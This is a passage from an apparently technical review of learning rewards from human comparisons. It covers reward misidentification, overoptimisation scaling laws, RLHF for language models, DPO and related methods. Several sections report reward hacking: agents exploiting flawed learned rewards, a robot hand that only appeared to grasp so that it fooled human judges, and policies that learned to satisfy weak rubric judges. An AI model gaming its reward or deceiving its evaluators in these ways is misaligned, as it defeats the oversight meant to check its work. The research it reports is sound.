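A judge may prefer a clip of the agent heading towards a door because they want it to go through. But the reward model can fit this preference by rewarding the agent for being near the door, and the agent can then collect that reward without ever going through.

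These annotators were labelling throughout training, but their later answers didn't correct the agent's behaviour. One likely reason is that a clip lasts only 1.7 seconds. It can show the agent walking towards a door, but not that it has already done so a hundred times. The system also kept every old label, so the early approval still counted.

### Accurate predictions based on the wrong features

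Researchers usually test whether a reward model predicts comparisons it was not trained on. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that an agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when its reward model predicts these comparisons well.

They used three simulated tasks: Reacher, a robot that feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task they trained an expert on the true reward, then made it take random actions between 0% and 100% of the time, which produced trajectories ranging from excellent to useless. A program compared every possible pair among 324 trajectories, giving 52,326 labels. A reward model learned from these labels, and an agent trained on its rewards for a million steps. These are the averages over three runs, next to those of an agent trained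 on the true reward:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Predicted return, agent trained on learned reward | Predicted return, agent trained on true reward | Success, agent trained on learned reward | Success, agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

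In every task, the reward model predicted a higher return for the failing agent than for the successful one. The policy training was therefore not at fault, because the failing agent had learned the behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Speed happened to correlate slightly with reward in the training data, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The agent could spin much faster than the arm did in the training data, and it got far more reward this way than it would have by reaching the target.

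In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. If the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, the difference is +10, and moving to 0 is an improvement on both measures, so the usual trajectories could not have revealed the mistake. Moving on to −10 puts the spoon behind the person's head, which is worse by distance but even better by signed difference.

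Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the results in Reacher. It did not help with feeding, where the model had misused a relevant input. Missing inputs also caused failures. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded only 4% of the time. An agent with the same limited view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

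Adding more labels does not reliably fix the problem either. As the number of labels rose from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 60%, but success in Reacher rose only from 4% to 10%, and scratching hardly improved. Given the feeding result, Tien and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they describe performance as very low whatever the amount of data. The largest set of labels is also less varied than its size suggests, because all 52,326 labels describe the same 324 trajectories.

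Accuracy on new pairs of clips was a poor predictor of which reward models would lead to good behaviour. With simulated errors in the labels, some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. The new pairs came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training data, so they couldn't test the model on the behaviour an agent would learn by optimising its reward.

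A program produced all the labels in these experiments before the agent began training. Comparisons collected during training would probably have exposed the spinning arm quickly, since it looks nothing like reaching for a target.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Overoptimisation is hard to measure with people, because tracking their true preferences throughout training takes many judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

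They optimised with either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest.

To measure how far this moved the policy from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes each answer. If every answer became 55 times as likely, the divergence would be about 4. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

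$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-$n$. The true reward then peaks at 1 when $d$ is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. By the time $d$ reaches 4, the whole gain has disappeared. The small model's score continues to rise, so the decline can't be detected from that score.

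Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence for the shape of the curve in this setting. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger policy did not overoptimise sooner, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

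The 2022 experiments did not produce a clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one using newer models and a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers.

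They also derived a limit in theory. If the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The reasoning is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the labels can't help to find anything better than the best of those, and the expected best of many random draws grows very slowly with their number.

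If $p$ is 1 and the gain follows this limit, going from 600 to 300,000 labels raises the gain by only about 40%. The formula also suggests optimising to a divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, so this 500-fold increase in labels would justify only about twice the divergence.

In the experiments, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest reward models, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. When the labels were noisy, $\log M$ fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for these models. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ was clearer for the larger reward models. The abstract reports fits of 97% to 99%, which is accurate for noise-free labels, but the fits for noisy labels were about 95% to 96%.

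The theory also assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so a label gives no information about answers that nobody compared. But reward models are useful because they generalise to such answers, so the good fit is better evidence for the curve than for the theory's explanation of it. Aouad and colleagues did not use human labels, collect labels online or train a policy.

### Which remedies help?

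Online labels have the best evidence for learning from clips, since stopping them caused clear failures in both the 2017 and 2018 experiments. Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of collecting labels in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time. If the constants stay the same and the policy moves an equal distance in each round, the true reward increases by

$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

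With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 4$, one round gives a true reward of 1.2, and four rounds give 4.0. This was a calculation, not an experiment, and they expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds. Even in theory, new rounds don't remove the ordinary overestimate that comes from picking the highest of many noisy predictions.

An ensemble of reward models can help if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three reward models score a clean backflip 5, 5 and 4, and a strange twist 9, 6 and 0. The twist has the higher average, 5.0 against 4.7, so an agent that maximises the average learns the twist. If the agent instead maximises the lowest of the three scores, it learns the backflip.

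Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2023 to 2025 in which ensembles and similarly cautious scoring reduced overoptimisation. The title of one of these papers, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble's members usually learn from the same labels, so they can share a mistake. For example, if every trajectory approaches the mouth from the front, three reward models may all learn to reward the signed difference.

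A third option is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from known behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the true reward for a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early is useful, but the learned reward can't show when to stop.

Tien and colleagues got a worse result when they trained a network to tell the agent's behaviour from the behaviour in the labelled data, and penalised the agent when the two looked different. The agent exploited this network too, and performance fell further. Penalising an agent for moving away from its starting behaviour also doesn't suit the backflip. It makes sense for a language model, which already writes reasonable answers at the start, but Hopper starts by flailing at random and has to learn to do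 something else.

### When the judge cannot see the fault

Online feedback works only if judges prefer the other clip when an agent exploits a loophole in one clip. In a 2017 blog post, OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object without grasping it, and the judges rewarded this because it looked like a successful grasp.

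More labels of the same kind would have made this worse, because the judges would have kept favouring the behaviour. An ensemble would not have helped, since every member would have learned from the same misleading answers. The reward model would also have looked highly accurate, because it correctly predicted the judges' choices.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see. Judges could then tell a hand in front of the object from a hand around it, so online feedback could work again. But the researchers could add the right cue only because they knew what was wrong. The post's animation shows that agents can fool judges in this way. The post gives no numbers, so it is unclear how often they do.

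Most of the experiments in this section could not have revealed this kind of failure. A program that reads the true score can't mistake a fake grasp for a real one, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model does not model any difference between what judges choose and what they want. The Atari results show that online feedback closes loopholes that the judge can recognise. Closing the others requires giving the judge information that the clip lacks, such as a second camera angle or a touch-sensor reading.

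## How did the method change when it was applied to language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used for Hopper, the observation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. A finished answer is a trajectory, so people can compare two answers much as they compare two clips. Three OpenAI papers applied the method to text between 2019 and 2022, and Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, co-authored all three.

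### Three steps from clips to chatbots

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model generated four continuations of a passage from a book, and people picked the happiest or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. Training on about 5,000 choices per task was enough for labellers to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

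Summaries needed more labels. After training on 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 98% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles and 71% in its summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

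Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. As with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object, the model learned to do what the labellers rewarded instead of what the researchers wanted.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore worked much more closely with their labellers, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. They collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from longer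 summaries, and controlling for length lowered the preference for the trained models by about 5 percentage points.

Each comparison took much longer to label. Stiennon and colleagues report that the training set took thousands of hours of labelling. Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison, whereas the 2017 contractors judged a pair of clips in 3 to 5 seconds.

The third paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), moved from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask for. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of roughly 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings contain about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of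 the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The InstructGPT result does not measure the effect of comparisons alone, because the model was also trained on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. But labellers preferred models trained on both demonstrations and comparisons to models trained only on demonstrations, so the comparisons also helped.

### Why both answers share a prompt

The two clips in a 2017 comparison usually started from different states. With text, it is easy to give the model the same prompt twice. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

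$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \text{logistic}\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Both answers begin in the same state and run to the end, so people can't prefer one because it had a better start. Partial return and regret also differ much less as explanations of people's choices under these conditions.

The labels still don't determine the constant added to the scores, and this constant can now differ from prompt to prompt. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores −1, the scores don't show which answer is better. This does little harm in training because the model's answers don't affect which prompts it gets.

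Ziegler and colleagues offered four answers at once so that labellers had to read the prompt only once. Ouyang and colleagues split rankings into pairs of answers, so each answer in a ranking of nine appeared in eight pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, this repetition made the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

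### One score from a network that can already read

Hopper's reward model scored each step and added up the scores. For text, all three OpenAI papers used a reward model that takes the prompt and the complete answer and outputs one number. The policy receives this number when it finishes writing and gets no reward for earlier tokens.

A reward model that scores the whole answer can take into account how its parts fit together. If an answer about backflips recommends a soft mat in its first sentence and a concrete floor in its last, the reward model can lower the score for the contradiction. Giving a single score also removes the incentive to make an answer longer to collect a small reward at every step.

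The method doesn't remove every bias towards length. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their larger reward model preferred the improved versions. When an edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

A reward model that started with random weights could learn to score Hopper's behaviour from 900 labels because its input was only 14 numbers. Learning enough about language to judge text would take far more labels than people can give. The researchers therefore started from a trained language model and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

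### The KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy $\pi$ on the learned score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model $\rho$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

On average, the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training makes an answer 55 times as likely, the penalty is 0.4, so the change is worthwhile only if the answer's score is high enough to offset the penalty.

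The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that people have judged, where the reward model is more reliable. It also acts as an entropy bonus, like the one in the 2017 robot experiments. In the style tasks, labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or descriptive, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

For a given reward model, the best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

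$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the original model can give only two answers, a vague one with a probability of 90% and a score of 0, and a clear one with a probability of 10% and a score of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the clear answer 23% of the time. This rises to 45% with $\beta = 0.5$ and to more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. An answer that the original model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. Direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model, starts from the same objective.

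Choosing the penalty weight $\beta$ is awkward because two runs with the same value can end up at quite different distances from the original model. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues instead set a target distance and automatically adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time to reach it. Stiennon and colleagues varied the penalty and found that a weak one led to overoptimisation, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

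Ouyang and colleagues added another term because training on preferences had made their model worse at some standard language tests. Their full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] + c\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is now the model trained on demonstrations. The last term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, and $c$ sets its weight. It greatly reduced the losses on the tests without making labellers like the answers less.

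### Collecting labels in batches

The 2017 system collected labels while the agent trained. Ziegler and colleagues tried this for summaries and compared it with collecting every label beforehand, on outputs from the original model. Labellers preferred the summaries from the model whose labels were collected during training. For Reddit posts, they preferred them 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results. For the style tasks, the two approaches worked equally well.

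They still advised against fully online collection. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training could stop the whole system. By the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. They recommended collecting a batch of labels, training the reward model, training the policy with the reward model frozen, and then starting again with answers from the new policy.

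Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches, and most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were between outputs from models trained only on demonstrations. Batches make the labels easier to check, but the policy can exploit a loophole in the reward model until the next batch arrives. This delay is probably less dangerous than it was for the Atari agents, because the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move in the meantime.

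### What a single score leaves out

Suppose a 200-token answer explains a backflip well but includes advice to land with straight knees. The reward model gives the answer a low score, which doesn't identify the tokens that caused it. Training may then make the good explanations less likely along with the bad advice. Over many answers these effects average out, but training is noisier and needs more examples.

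People could score each part of an answer separately. Researchers have done this for mathematical reasoning, where each step is right or wrong, and call the result a process reward model. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, point out that a single phrase in a summary or a conversation is much harder to judge than the whole. Their method learns rewards for short segments of text from ordinary comparisons of whole answers.

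A language model first divides the text into segments, starting a new one wherever its prediction of the next token is very uncertain, on the reasoning that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new phrase. The reward model scores each segment given the text before it, and the average of these scores goes into the Bradley-Terry model. If the segments of the backflip answer score 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and −1.4, the answer scores 0.1. Nobody labels the bad segment, so the reward model has to learn which one it is from many comparisons, as with Hopper's steps.

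In policy training, each segment's reward is spread evenly over its tokens. The policy maximises the sum of these rewards, but the reward model learned from averages, and this mismatch could favour long answers. For example, adding a segment worth 0.5 to an answer whose segments are all worth 0.5 raises the sum but not the average. To keep training stable, Yin and colleagues subtract the typical reward for a segment's position in the answer and rescale the result. This also makes an ordinary extra segment worth roughly zero.

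These are their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests, adjusted for the length of the answers:

| Starting model | Before training | One score per answer | Reward per token | Reward per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini | 18.9% | 27.1% | 27.8% | 31.1% |
| Phi3.1-mini | 14.9% | 19.4% | 22.5% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 16.3% | 21.2% | 23.8% | 25.1% |

Rewards for segments did best with all three models. Scoring smaller units does not always help, since rewards for whole sentences lowered Phi3-mini's result to 25.6%. With the other two models, rewards for single tokens did better than one score per answer on every reported test except for one near-tie, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that token rewards generally fail to improve on a single score fits only Phi3-mini. Language models judged all the answers, so the results don't directly show what people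 would prefer.

An ordinary reward model learns to score only complete answers, so it cannot reliably score individual segments. When the researchers used one this way, Phi3-mini's win rate fell to 14.4%, below its level before training.

### Agents that use tools

Identifying which steps led to a good or bad result matters even more when a language model acts as an agent. It may search the web, run code, read the output and search again before it answers, and one bad search can ruin a long run. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes human labels for each step as prohibitively expensive, and notes that reward models trained for one kind of task often fail on others.

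*SCI-PRM* (2026) presents a process reward model for scientific questions that a model answers with tools. It scores each step given the question and everything so far, and the score for a run of $T$ steps is

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t - \lambda T,$$

where $f_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $\lambda$ is a penalty per step. This is close to the partial return of a clip. The penalty matters because runs differ in length. Suppose one run has four good steps worth 0.8 each and another has eight mediocre steps worth 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the longer run wins by 3.2 to 2.8, but with $\lambda = 0.3$ the shorter one wins by 2.0 to 1.6. The penalty acts like the constant that decided whether Hopper should flip or fall.

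The program can use this score to choose the best of several runs, or as a reward in training, alongside checks that the final answer is right and the tools ran properly. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) uses a method closer to the original comparisons. Its reward models are given what the agent has done so far and two possible next actions, and learn to pick the better one.

### What preference reward models do now

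In June 2025, *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* still called the Bradley-Terry model the dominant approach to training reward models. But many language models now learn much of what they can do from rewards that don't involve preferences. For example, a program can compare a math answer with a known solution or run code against tests. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), automatic checks are reliable but need a checkable result, while preference reward models work almost anywhere but need preference labels and can be opaque.

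Rubrics are the newer alternative for tasks without a checkable result. A rubric for the backflip question might include criteria such as explaining the take-off, describing the landing and warning beginners to practise with a coach. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts into a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that this makes training depend heavily on the quality of the judge. Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining the two worked better than using either alone.

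At least one major developer has dropped the kind of reward model used for InstructGPT. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the language model evaluates answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. By DeepSeek's own assessment, this works better and needs only a small set of human annotations.

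Some language models are still trained with preference data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". This doesn't establish that Anthropic trains a conventional reward model, because preference data can also be used to train a system to write and apply rubrics. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for a prompt and another uses the rubric to choose between two answers. Both models are trained on whether the choice matches a recorded preference.

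Rubrics learned from human preferences can be better than rubrics that people write directly. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), agents that write research reports did better when trained with learned rubrics than with general rubrics written by people or rubrics generated by GPT-5. Developers now rely less on a single learned score, but they can still use human comparisons to determine what the rubrics reward.

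The replacement can also fail in a familiar way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with weak judges earned increasing reward while their scores from a stronger panel of judges levelled off. The policies increasingly learned to write answers that the weak judges accepted and the panel rejected.

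## How can a policy be trained on preferences without a reward model?

OpenAI's researchers fitted a reward model to people's comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a language model can learn from the comparisons in a single stage of supervised training. Their method, DPO, uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The formula turns a reward into a policy, but we can also reverse it to calculate, for any policy, a reward that would make that policy the best one. DPO adjusts the policy until the reward calculated from it predicts people's choices.

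### Deriving the loss

With its normalising constant written out, the formula for the best policy is

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\rho$ is the original model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

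$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The earlier example of the vague and clear answers shows that this works. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy raised the probability of the clear answer from 10% to 23.2%, a log-ratio of 0.84, and lowered that of the vague one from 90% to 76.8%, a log-ratio of −0.16. Adding $\log Z$, which is 0.16 here, to each log-ratio gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

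The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. If people preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log\,\text{logistic}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\rho(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\rho(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

Every term in this loss is easy to compute. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any reward can be written in this form after subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt. The subtraction changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

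### The loss for one pair

A long answer has a tiny probability, so it is easier to work with logarithms. Suppose training with $\beta = 0.1$ has changed two answers as follows:

| Answer | Log-probability, original model | Log-probability now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −50 | −48 | +2 |
| Rejected | −45 | −46 | −1 |

The preferred answer leads by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so its predicted probability of winning is 57.4% and the loss is 0.554. Before training, both changes were zero and the loss was 0.693. The rejected answer is still more likely than the preferred one, but the loss depends only on how much each answer's probability has changed from the original model.

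The gradient makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight of $\beta(1 - \hat P)$, where $\hat P$ is the predicted probability of the choice people made. Here the weight is 0.1 × 0.426. The factor $1 - \hat P$ also scales the gradient when training a reward model, and it shrinks as the prediction improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

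*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty is now implicit, since it enters only through $\rho$. Its strength, $\beta$, still matters. To predict a 73% preference, the policy needs a lead of 1, which means changing the odds between the two answers by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move much further from the original model, as it does in reinforcement learning.

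The loss doesn't determine which answers gain probability. If the log-probability of the preferred answer had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 4, the loss would also be 0.554, even though both answers would be less likely than before.

In practice, developers collect pairs of answers from the original model, have people label them, and train on this fixed set, so the language model doesn't need to write any answers during training. If the pairs come from an unknown model, as in many public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model to imitate the preferred answers and use it as $\rho$. In their 2023 tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning with a reward model, or better.

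### Why this does not carry over to clips

The same derivation works for Hopper if the simulator is deterministic and the two trajectories start from the same pose and run to the end of the episode. The starting pose is then like a prompt and each trajectory is like an answer, so the constant $Z$ cancels as before. Clips from the middle of different trajectories don't share a starting pose or run to the end of the episode, so they don't meet these conditions.

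Suppose $\beta\log Z$ is 8 for a trajectory that starts with Hopper standing and 2 for one that starts with it lying down, because much more reward is available from a standing start. The standing trajectory earns a total reward of 7 and the other earns 4. A judge who compares these totals prefers the standing trajectory 95% of the time. But for the best policy, the log-ratio terms are 7 − 8 = −1 and 4 − 2 = 2, so the DPO loss assigns only a 5% probability to that choice. Training on such labels would push the policy away from the best one.

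Random transitions cause a different problem. In the earlier gambling example, the same action led to a reward of 11 or −10. The policy controls whether to gamble but not the outcome, so the log-ratio is the same for a win and a loss and can't match rewards that differ by 21. If the judge compares a win with a loss, DPO predicts a 50% chance that the judge prefers the win, whatever the policy does.

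A language model answering a single prompt avoids both problems, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. Once the model interacts with a user or searches the web, its output no longer determines its next input. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) called it an open question how to solve general problems without inferring a reward. Two methods from 2023 had already partly solved this for fixed sets of recorded behaviour.

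### Calculating the reward from Q

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, start from the fact that, for a fixed policy, the $Q$-function contains the same information as the reward. Since $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, the reward is

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If pushing off from a crouch has a $Q$ of 14, the next state is worth 13 on average and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the push itself must earn 14 − 12.87 = 1.13.

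The method trains a $Q$-network instead of a reward network. For each labelled pair of clips, the program sums the per-step rewards implied by $Q$ over each clip, then updates $Q$ using the gradient of the standard partial return loss. Between these updates, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy and updates the value function $V$, so that $Q$ comes to describe the best policy for the implied reward.

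The clips can start in different states because each step has its own reward, as in the 2017 method. Transitions can also be random, since $V(s')$ is averaged over the possible next states.

The undetermined constant needs more care here than in an ordinary reward model. Adding 1 to every reward changes none of the predicted choices, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it raises every $Q$ by 100. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep raising $Q$ until it reaches its maximum, which may never happen if the implied rewards can drift upwards. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty on the squared implied rewards, which keeps the rewards near zero. They prove that the method then finds the best policy for the reward that minimises the loss plus the penalty, if the reinforcement learning algorithm converges and this reward is unique.

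The method removes the reward network but still relies on a learned reward, because one can be recovered from $Q$ with a subtraction. It also keeps the assumption that people judge by partial return, and most of the components of reinforcement learning. It has one fewer network to train and tune than standard methods, which may use four.

### Replacing the advantage with a log-probability

The example with the standing and lying starts suggests another solution. Its log-ratio terms, −1 and 2, measure how well each trajectory did compared with what its starting state allowed, so they would be the right numbers if people judged by regret. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on the assumption that people judge this way.

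They use reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which has a weight of $\alpha$. The best policy then doesn't always take the best action. It takes each action with a probability that depends on its optimal advantage:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a \mid s).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, an action that the best policy takes half the time has an advantage of −0.35, and one that it takes 10% of the time has an advantage of −1.15. The regret model needs only the sum of the advantages in each clip, so the policy's own log-probabilities can take their place. If people preferred clip $A$ to clip $B$, the loss is

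$$-\log\,\text{logistic}\left(\alpha\sum_{t \in A}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_{t \in B}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right).$$

Suppose each clip has three steps and there is no discounting. The policy gives the actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and those in clip B probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The sums of the logarithms are −2.12 and −5.12. Multiplying their difference by $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 1.50, so the predicted probability that the human prefers clip A is 82%, and the loss is 0.20 if they do. For a robot like Hopper, whose motor commands can take any value in a range, probability densities replace the probabilities.

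The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so no separate constant is needed for each starting state. Adding 1 to every advantage would make the probabilities sum to more than 1, which rules out the constant that could trap Knox and colleagues' agents in a loop. Random transitions are not a problem, because regret doesn't depend on luck. DPO is the special case in which each clip is one step long and both clips start in the same state.

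Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited labels from a judge who follows the regret model, the method recovers the best policy. With limited labels, many policies fit equally well, and some of them favour actions that appear in no clip. In the example, a policy that made both clips ten times less likely would have the same loss of 0.20, and the missing probability could go to any other actions. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 0.59 for the original policy and 0.89 for the one that makes both clips less likely, so training pushes the policy to stay close to recorded behaviour.

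The method needs only one network and no reinforcement learning. Most of its tests used robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and 64-step clips, labelled by a program that estimated regret using an expert agent. These labels fit the method's central assumption by design. More comparisons per clip helped on every task but one.

Human labels were scarcer, with 100 or 500 answers per dataset, so the researchers first trained a network to predict which of two whole clips a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. This network doesn't give rewards to single steps, but it is still a learned model of people's preferences, and it can be wrong about pairs that nobody judged. Hejna and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes the judge's discount factor is known, and that this factor would be hard to explain to a real person.

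### Policy gradients from pairs

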